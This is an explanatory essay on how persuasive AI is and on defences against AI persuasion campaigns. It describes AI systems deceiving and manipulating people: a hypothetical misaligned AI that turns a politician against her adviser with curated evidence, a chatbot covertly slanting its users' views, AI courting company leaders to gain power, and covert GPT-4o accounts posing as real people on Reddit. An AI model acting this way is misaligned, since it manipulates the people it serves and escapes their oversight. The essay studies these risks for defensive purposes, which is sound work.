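Chatbots may not be a cheap way to persuade people either. The researchers estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for YouTube advertisements. But they assumed that an advertisement works only 1% as well in real life as in an experiment, and they applied no such discount to the chatbot. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would lower the cost of persuading someone with an advertisement to about $7.

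### How large onward spread could be

The shift per person is the best measured of these factors, with tens of thousands of participants across many experiments. Follow-ups of up to ten months give some idea of how much of the shift lasts. Only a few small tests have measured the share of people who engage. The values of R in the tables are illustrations, not estimates.

R equals the share of converts who pass the opinion on, multiplied by the number of people each of them reaches and the chance of convincing each person reached. Suppose one convert in ten posts about the opinion. For R to be 0.9, each post has to convince nine people on average. If a post persuades people about as well as the campaign advertisements that moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, about 1,300 people have to see it. For an R of 0.2, the number is about 290. Few people's political posts reach 1,300 readers,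 but a friend's advice over dinner may be far more convincing than an advertisement.

R probably also depends on the claim. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people were more willing to post about corrections than about embarrassing claims, which suggests that embarrassing claims have a lower R. False practical advice that sounds like common sense, such as boiling water to remove lead, could have a higher R than either.

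The number of times people share a post is a poor guide to R. Reposts increased exposure to the Russian posts of 2016 four- or fivefold, but the posts had no detectable effect on opinion.

### Why some researchers expect a larger danger

In 2020, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that persuasion tools might improve faster than people's defences against them. He had in mind programs that tailor propaganda, choose what appears in a news feed or coach someone during a conversation. Earlier propagandists learned slowly from vague signs of success, whereas an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

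Kokotajlo did not expect sudden or massive improvement. He expected society's collective judgment to get somewhat worse, making it harder to notice and solve other problems, and thought even this could contribute to wars or revolutions. He also expected groups with more money and data to get better tools, leaving the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

One of his examples is a tool that makes ideas spread 10% more readily, which he considers a big deal. How much it matters depends on how readily the ideas already spread. A 10% rise in R from 0.2 to 0.22 increases the total effect by less than 3%, but a 10% rise from 0.8 to 0.88 increases it by two thirds.

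In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) was more sceptical that short conversations could change people's minds. She doubted that a stranger could easily change anyone's important decisions, because people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly throughout human evolution. She also noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

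Barnes thought persuasion was limited mainly by how much time the persuader could spend with each person. Friends and partners have that time and probably influence people much more than campaigns do. An AI companion, tutor or assistant would have it too, and she compared its possible influence to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. Training such a system seemed affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to have 30 million ten-minute conversations and report their opinions at the end of each.

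On her account, an AI can keep someone's opinion shifted without convincing them permanently, as long as they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off. Suppose a monthly conversation shifts someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later. After a single conversation, 4 points would remain by the next month. With regular conversations, the shift would eventually vary between about 7 points just before each one and 17 points just after. This assumes that each conversation adds as much as the first, which existing follow-ups haven't tested.

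Barnes also worried that people who feared manipulation by a rival group's AI might let themselves and their children see only material that matched their own ideology. In the extreme case, society could split into isolated groups unable to cooperate, or an authoritarian government could become very hard to remove.

She gave a 30% chance that a persuasive assistant would become possible well before AI systems could make and carry out long-term plans, though she called her numbers "very made-up". In her scenario, people trust the assistant even when they can't check its answers, because the answers they could check were right. They also let it filter their news. By 2026, most users trusted AI's factual answers, but hardly anyone relied on a chatbot as their main source of news.

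Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside warned in 2023 that highly persuasive AI systems could, if common enough, contribute to people losing control of their own future. People normally correct bad policies by discussing them. If AI systems shaped that discussion, including the discussion of how to govern AI, people could lose the ability to notice their mistakes.

### The missing real-world effects

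These arguments mostly concern what could happen, but Tadepalli looks at what already has. He points out that any campaign or intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champion debaters, so the models' influence should be visible somewhere.

He finds little sign of it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on foreign operations that used ChatGPT to influence opinion. Its first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

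Tadepalli thinks that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, partly because people willing to take part may not hold their views very strongly. Researchers who ran some of the largest experiments share part of this concern. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, they warned that long conversations full of information may be hard to achieve outside a study, and that there are probably limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

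In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

Text messages to voters show how hard it is to get and keep people's attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used them as a candidate, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel heard. In the campaign where 1.7% of voters replied, Tadepalli says, only 10% to 20% of them were still engaged an hour or more later. That is two or three of every thousand people contacted.

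Results can be very different when people ask for arguments. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there using GPT-4o. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. They also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people outside a laboratory, but these people had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments.

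Linch nevertheless rates current AI systems somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention. He gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments. That is reasonable for judging how much influence AI has now, but less reliable for judging how much an AI would have if it already had people's attention.

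### Competition and adaptation

Persuaders also compete. If two campaigns use equally good chatbots, their effects on voters should partly cancel out, and a campaign can also answer an opponent's chatbot with ordinary advertisements or volunteers. Competition works less well if one side has much better tools, as Kokotajlo expected. It also doesn't correct errors that no organised group has a reason to oppose. For example, rival parties would spend money on a dispute over taxes but not on telling people that boiling water doesn't remove lead.

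People may also learn to resist. The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* raises this objection, then argues against it. Unlike software, which stays vulnerable to an attack until someone fixes it, people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The weak response to awards from strangers on Reddit may be an early sign of this. But people can adapt to a tactic only if they notice it, and a wary public may also ignore accurate warnings.

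### What the 2026 midterms can show

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Tadepalli reports that Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and then lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that polls partly missed. In key races, the polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points.

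Campaigns acknowledged that AI-generated political advertisements were not very effective. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use them. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

The election result is good evidence against the advertisements having a huge effect, but it is weak evidence against a modest one, because nobody can observe how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. At an estimated cost of $100 per vote for YouTube advertisements, the Republican spending would have gained about 1.5 million more votes than everyone else's. If about 110 million people voted, that is 1.4% of them, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. At an estimated $7 per vote, the advantage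 would have been about 21 million votes, and nothing like that happened.

The result also provides little evidence about conversations. An AI-generated video may be cheaper to make than an ordinary one, but neither can answer a viewer's objections.

According to Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), the data that AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them target future advertisements at "hyper-specific audiences". Such targeting might help a campaign find people who are open to its message. But once a conversation has begun, giving a model information about the person has done little to make it more persuasive.

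### An AI that people already use

A campaign has to persuade people to start a conversation, but the company behind a popular chatbot doesn't. Around half of American adults use chatbots, roughly 130 million people, as in the advertising example. Suppose one AI served all of them and covertly argued for a policy that half of them opposed. If it moved those opponents by the one percentage point found in the field experiment, 650,000 people would change sides. That is about 11 times as many as the advertising campaign would still have on its side after a month, although the effect per person is a fifth as large.

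This comparison is rough. Several companies share the market, and a chatbot with a third of the users would change about 220,000 minds. Some of the effect would fade after the eight weeks. On the other hand, an AI that controlled search results, news summaries or a social media feed could decide which subjects people saw.

Tadepalli explicitly leaves this case aside because he is interested in whether experiments on direct persuasion predict real-world effects. The failures he describes all involve outsiders competing for attention, so they are little evidence about an AI that controls a default channel, one people use without deciding to each time.

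Such an effect would also be hard to detect. Researchers measure persuasion by comparing people who received a message with similar people who didn't. If every user of a channel gets the same slant, researchers may have no unexposed group to compare them with. A gradual change in opinion could also look like an ordinary political trend.

People who don't control a chatbot can still influence its answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American campaigns are learning to shape what chatbots tell voters. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that supports liberal candidates, said candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team built a system for this purpose, so he has some reason to emphasise that control. The effect on voters in 2026 was probably small in any case, because few of them asked a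 chatbot about the election.

### Winning over a few powerful people

An AI might not need to change public opinion if it could persuade the people who make important decisions. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to make a politician distrust her longtime adviser. The AI has given her excellent advice for months, and once, when she ignored its warning, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over several weeks, she receives evidence against the adviser from staff, a think-tank report and letters from constituents, much of it shaped by the same AI. When she asks for the other side, the AI shows her the weakest counterarguments.

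In this scenario, the politician has good reasons to trust the AI, because it is usually right and colleagues who refuse to use it fall behind. The AI only has to convince her of something plausible that she has no time to check, and the essay doesn't assume that it could convince her of just anything. A second AI might expose the deception, but only if it had access to the politician and a reason to do so.

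*slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could target the leaders of AI companies. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and their companies reach close to a billion people and write software used almost everywhere. The essay argues that an AI could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It cites Lenin and Napoleon as proof that individuals can seize a state. But both examples come from the few who succeeded, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail.

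The danger depends heavily on how many people have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning over each of ten leaders, independently of the others. Its chance of success is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if any one of them is enough, but only about 0.015% if it needs six. Anyone it fails to win over might also report it.

The laboratory experiments are little help in choosing a realistic figure to replace the 10%. Their participants had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy, while a leader who gives an AI more power may risk her career. Leaders also have staff who can object. But the 0.015% depends on the ten leaders judging independently, and it would be far too low if they and their staff all relied on the same AI for advice.

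## Defences, and which step of the spread each one acts on

A defence can reduce any of the factors that determine how many people a persuader convinces. Reducing onward spread helps most when R is high. If people become 10% less likely to pass a claim on, an R of 0.9 falls to 0.81, which cuts the total number of people convinced by almost half. An R of 0.2 falls to 0.18, which cuts that total by only about 2%.

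### Company rules on persuasion

AI companies can act earliest, by training a model to refuse, banning users who misuse it or holding back a model that persuades too well. OpenAI used to track persuasion among the most serious risks of its models. Its first framework, from 2023, reserved the highest danger level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

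OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer covers persuasion. The new version is limited to severe harm, defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit. The company also created a list of "research categories" for dangers that need more study, but did not include persuasion. Instead, it prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning, lobbying or manipulating political views, and investigates influence operations. It argues that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

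Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for society to act doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting itself. OpenAI's definition suits sudden catastrophes but would miss the gradual decline in collective judgment that Kokotajlo feared, because no single event would kill thousands. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced further changes to the framework, but the plans concern security, monitoring and alignment, not persuasion.

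In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company still calls this level exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, reasoning that the harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. Both companies therefore rely partly on defences outside their own products.

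Google DeepMind (2026) tests a model by randomly assigning people to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI without such instructions or a comparison without AI. It then measures changes in people's attitudes and behaviour, along with the model's propensity to manipulate. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assess harmful manipulation.

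The company defines the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this reliance on internal judgment. A model that manipulates people too poorly to reach the threshold can also still be willing to try. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request to persuade, even on subjects such as radicalisation, while GPT and Claude models almost never agreed on extreme topics.

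A model that refuses requests on extreme topics may still comply on others. Claude Opus 4.6 readily promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. The best measured defence of this kind is their instruction to the model to use only accurate arguments, which cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds. But an operator can avoid all these rules by running a freely downloadable model and removing its safeguards.

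### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act bans marketing or using an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty to cause such harm.

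Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed the timetable for other parts of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay to the rules on high-risk systems the most consequential change.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Users must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
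| Developers of new systems must mark AI output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking duty for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including AI meant to influence how people vote | 2 December 2027 |

The law firm Cobalt notes that content in circulation before August 2026 doesn't need a mark. AI-written text doesn't have to be disclosed if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaking the disclosure and marking rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

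The ban would be hard to apply to slight influence over many people. If a popular chatbot moved its users' views on a tax by one percentage point, no user would have suffered an obvious significant harm.

Disclosing that an AI wrote a message may do little to weaken its argument. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some people were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Most people believed the labels, but the AI label did not make the messages less persuasive.

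AI labels could help more when many AI accounts post in the same place. If ten accounts in the neighbourhood thread are all labelled as AI, a resident has less reason to count them as ten neighbours. But an operator who wants them to pass as neighbours has a reason not to label them, so disclosure rules mainly affect people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Detecting accounts that are too alike

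Platforms can look for deceptive accounts by comparing how accounts behave, which doesn't rely on the accounts' honesty. Suppose 1,000 links are circulating on a platform and each account shares ten of them a day. If two accounts choose independently and at random, an average of only 0.1 of their links will match (10 × 10 ÷ 1,000). If eight match, the accounts almost certainly have something in common, such as an operator. Real users often share the same popular links, so detectors give more weight to rare ones. They also compare other behaviour, such as the timing of posts.

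This approach looks for the statistical patterns that shared error leaves, without judging whether anyone is wrong. Schroeder and colleagues recommend it partly because a platform that judges coordination doesn't have to act as a "central arbiter of truth". They want platforms to run detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them.

Swarms of AI accounts can vary their wording, timing and apparent interests, so they are harder to catch than older bots that copied and pasted. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train the accounts to imitate genuine grassroots movements, whose members also post in sudden bursts. They expect detection to make each swarm more expensive and more likely to be exposed, but not to stop every one. They propose testing detectors against simulated swarms, but haven't measured how much detection would reduce a swarm's influence.

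Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView for about four months, and the forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them.

A detector can also flag real people by mistake. Suppose 1% of a million accounts belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of genuine accounts. It will flag 9,000 swarm accounts and 9,900 genuine ones, so just over half of the flagged accounts will be genuine. If it flagged only 0.1% of genuine accounts, that would be 990 accounts, or about 10% of those flagged. Many of the people wrongly flagged would probably be campaigners, because they coordinate their posts as swarms do.

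Schroeder and colleagues suggest telling people promptly when a platform flags their account, so they can contest it. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let each user decide whether to hide them. A label would be a milder penalty than a ban, but a swarm could send false reports to get its opponents labelled. Platforms may also be reluctant to look hard for fake accounts, because these inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest barring platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that governments could use such powers to punish platforms selectively.

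### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could instead ask every account holder to show that they are a real person. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described "personhood credentials", which would let people do this without telling the platform who they are. An organisation would check that someone is a real person and issue them one credential. Cryptography would then let a website confirm that a visitor holds a valid credential and has not already used it to open an account there. Two websites could not link the same person's accounts.

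This would directly limit the number of voices, because an operator who wanted a thousand accounts on one website would need a thousand people's credentials. But some people would sell or lend theirs, and a person with a valid credential could still let an AI write every post. Schroeder and colleagues add that criminals can hijack verified accounts and that millions of internet users have no identity documents. Scanning faces or eyes instead would create privacy risks.

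Simpler systems that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who may only be safe speaking anonymously. South Korea required large websites to verify their users' identities from 2007. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million of one company's users. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding that it restricted free speech without clear evidence that illegal posts had declined.

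Schroeder and colleagues favour letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic checks against hijacking. A whistleblower would still have to trust the organisation that issues the credentials, which in some countries would be the government she wants to criticise. A small subscription fee would avoid identity checks, but it would deter poor users more than a well-funded operator.

### Recording where content came from

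Provenance records apply a similar idea to pictures, sound and video. Under the C2PA standard, which OpenAI and other companies support, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. If someone alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. Some AI developers also watermark the output itself with a pattern that software can detect but people don't notice.

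A valid signature can show that a particular camera took a photograph, but not that the caption is true. Metro Bank's share price really was falling, so evidence of the fall would have passed any provenance check. Platforms often strip the provenance record from uploaded files, and screenshots don't preserve it. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery, at least until almost every honest publisher uses one. If readers come to expect a label on AI content, they may also trust unlabelled fakes more. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

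### Changing what people share

Other defences work on people who are about to pass something on. One is the accuracy prompt, which might ask someone whether a single unrelated headline is true. It can help because people often share things without thinking about accuracy, even though they care about it when reminded. In 2022, Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 Americans and found that accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%.

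The effect is smaller on real platforms. Hause Lin and colleagues tested accuracy reminders as advertisements in an experiment with 33 million Facebook users. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminders reduced the likelihood of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. Even a reduction that small could matter for a claim that spreads readily. If each share of a post leads to 0.9 more on average, permanently lowering that rate by 2.6% would cut the total from ten shares to about eight. But the effect of reminders wears off, so a platform would have to keep repeating them, and users might learn to ignore them.

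Friction makes sharing take slightly more effort. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter encouraged users to add a comment whenever they reposted something. The company reported that total sharing fell by 20%, although many of the comments were only one word long. In the same year, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times, and reported a 70% fall in such messages. If each share leads to an average of 0.9 further shares, a chain averages ten shares in total, counting the first. Cutting the 0.9 by 20% would reduce that total to about 3.6.

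Friction would slow true messages, such as the water company's warning about lead, as well as false ones. It can help if the delay gives a correction time to arrive, but it helps much less against an operator whose accounts can each post the claim separately.

Prebunking warns people about misleading techniques before they meet them, often using a harmless example. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about tricks such as false dilemmas and emotionally manipulative language, and showed some of them as advertisements on YouTube. In a one-question test of 22,632 users within a day, those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to recognise the trick. In five later experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the benefit of games faded faster. Reminders helped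 restore it.

Learning to recognise a trick doesn't necessarily help people tell true claims from false ones. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with prebunking games in 2023, they found that the games mostly made people more likely to call any news false. Warnings about tricks may also work less well against AI persuasion, which relies more on large numbers of factual claims than on emotional language. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew that an AI would try to change their minds were no harder to persuade.

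### How Community Notes looks for agreement

On X, volunteers can propose short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. This system, called Community Notes, doesn't publish the notes with the most votes. It publishes those that win support from people who usually disagree. Its basic model explains each rating as a sum:

rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

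The algorithm takes only the ratings as input and estimates every other number from them. It infers viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, and uses them to explain as much of each note's support as it can. The remaining support counts as the note's helpfulness, and the note appears if this is high enough.

Suppose the raters in the town are 80 critics of the water company and 20 defenders. The last column shows the average of the two groups' support, a simple substitute for the model's measure of helpfulness.

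| Note | Critics who approve | Defenders who approve | All raters | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company hid the lead" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| "Boiling doesn't remove lead" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A plain majority vote would favour the first note, but Community Notes would favour the second because support for the first depends on which side the rater is on.

Agreement across the divide is also stronger evidence that a note is accurate than agreement within one side. Suppose critics approve 90% of accurate notes that make the company look bad, but also 80% of inaccurate ones. A critic's approval then adds only ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, to the log-odds that such a note is accurate. If defenders approve 40% of the accurate notes and 10% of the inaccurate ones, a defender's approval adds ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. It would take about 12 critics judging independently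 to provide as much evidence as one defender, and more if some critics copied one another.

The method can't remove an error that both sides share. Critics and defenders both remember last summer's bacteria, so both might approve a note that recommends boiling. The method also fails when an accurate note embarrasses one side so much that its members won't approve it. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared publicly, though many of them may have been poor.

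### How much notes reduce spread

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, comparing those that received a published note with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by less than 12% over a post's whole life. If the overall drop was about 12%, only about a quarter of the reposts would have happened after the note appeared.

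Early in the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, Bloomberg found that a typical Community Note took more than seven hours to appear on false posts about the conflict. A study of Twitter data by Jürgen Pfeffer and colleagues, published the same year, found that a typical tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no clear reduction in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter introduced notes to all its users, and suggested that the notes came too late. People are also more likely to delete a post that receives a note, an effect these figures don't fully capture.

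In July 2025, X began letting AI programs propose Community Notes. People still rate the notes, and an AI-written note needs the same cross-party support as any other. AI has therefore changed the supply of notes more than how the system chooses among them. It can draft a note within seconds and cover posts that no volunteer has time for, but the draft still has to wait for enough people to rate it.

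AI can also improve the wording of notes. Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine existing notes on a post into many new drafts, then used a simulated jury of raters to pick one. People preferred the chosen draft to the best existing note 75% of the time.

However, raters have to judge whether a note convinces them, so an AI that learns to win high ratings could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. If one model writes many of the notes, its omissions will affect posts on every subject. If raters on both sides ask the same chatbot whether a note is right, their agreement no longer comes from independent judgments.

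### What a correction leaves behind

People who accept a correction may still rely on the original claim. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a cupboard contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked, for example, why there was so much smoke. Researchers call this the continued influence effect.

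The false belief about the fire had less influence when the correction gave another cause. One explanation is that people prefer a complete but wrong story to one with a gap in it. The water company should therefore add an explanation when it denies that boiling removes lead. It could say that boiling kills germs but leaves the metal behind, and name a filter that removes it.

After a correction, a false claim keeps a small part of its influence on average. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that the remaining influence amounted to a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections rarely make people believe a falsehood more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this "backfire effect" on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and did not find it.

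Unlike the correcting AI in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a public note can't respond to what each person has heard, and many people who saw the original post will never see the note. The effect of a correction can also fade while the false claim keeps circulating, and repetition makes the claim seem truer.

### Institutions that watch the whole system

No single defence covers every step, and different organisations control different steps. In 2020, Seger and colleagues described epistemic security as a task that spans many fields and institutions. Their recommendations aimed to direct research and money where they would help most. Seger's later work for Demos treats epistemic security as part of crisis preparation. In Southport, for example, a plan for releasing confirmed facts quickly might have left less room for invented stories about the attacker.

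Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence of influence operations and publish verified reports. Regulators in each country could then decide how to respond. Vetted researchers would get access to data under privacy safeguards, and journalists and whistleblowers would contribute evidence that platforms' own figures might miss. Serious cases that cross borders could prompt an impartial international investigation. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that many politicians spread misleading claims themselves and may not want such an observatory.

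France already has an agency, VIGINUM, that does part of this work. The government set it up in 2021 to detect foreign interference online, and in February 2024 it exposed the Pravda network. This shows that a specialised body can find an operation and publish the evidence, but not how much the exposure reduced the network's influence. The network was still publishing long afterwards.

### Could a guardian of truth spread errors itself?

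An institution that decided what everyone should believe could become a source of shared error. Even if it were right about 95% of claims, it would mislead the whole country about the other 5%, and people who trusted it would stop contributing their own evidence. A shared AI label has the same problem, but a government could also punish people who disagreed.

Official bodies have made such errors. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made, then stopped because the question was still open. The WHO's mistake was ordinary for a new disease, but many governments and platforms relied on its advice, so they were likely to repeat it.

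Several less accurate bodies can together be right more often than one more accurate body. If five independent bodies are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. Giving different users separate AI signals relies on the same principle, as does using local aggregators that specialise in one subject. If the bodies disagreed publicly, people would also be able to see that a question was unsettled.

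Judging behaviour instead of truth avoids some of the difficulty, because a platform can remove a thousand fake accounts without ruling on what they claimed. But someone still has to decide which coordination is deceptive, and VIGINUM's legal definition of interference includes plainly inaccurate or misleading content. Schroeder and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers have proved accurate and consistent, so refusing ever to judge a claim would discard useful evidence.

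Mistakes are easier to correct when a fact-checker publishes her evidence than when a censor deletes the claim, because deletion also removes the discussion that might have exposed the error. Having several bodies judge claims helps only if they reach their conclusions separately. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, five bodies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and if all five repeat what the same AI system tells them, they are equivalent to one.
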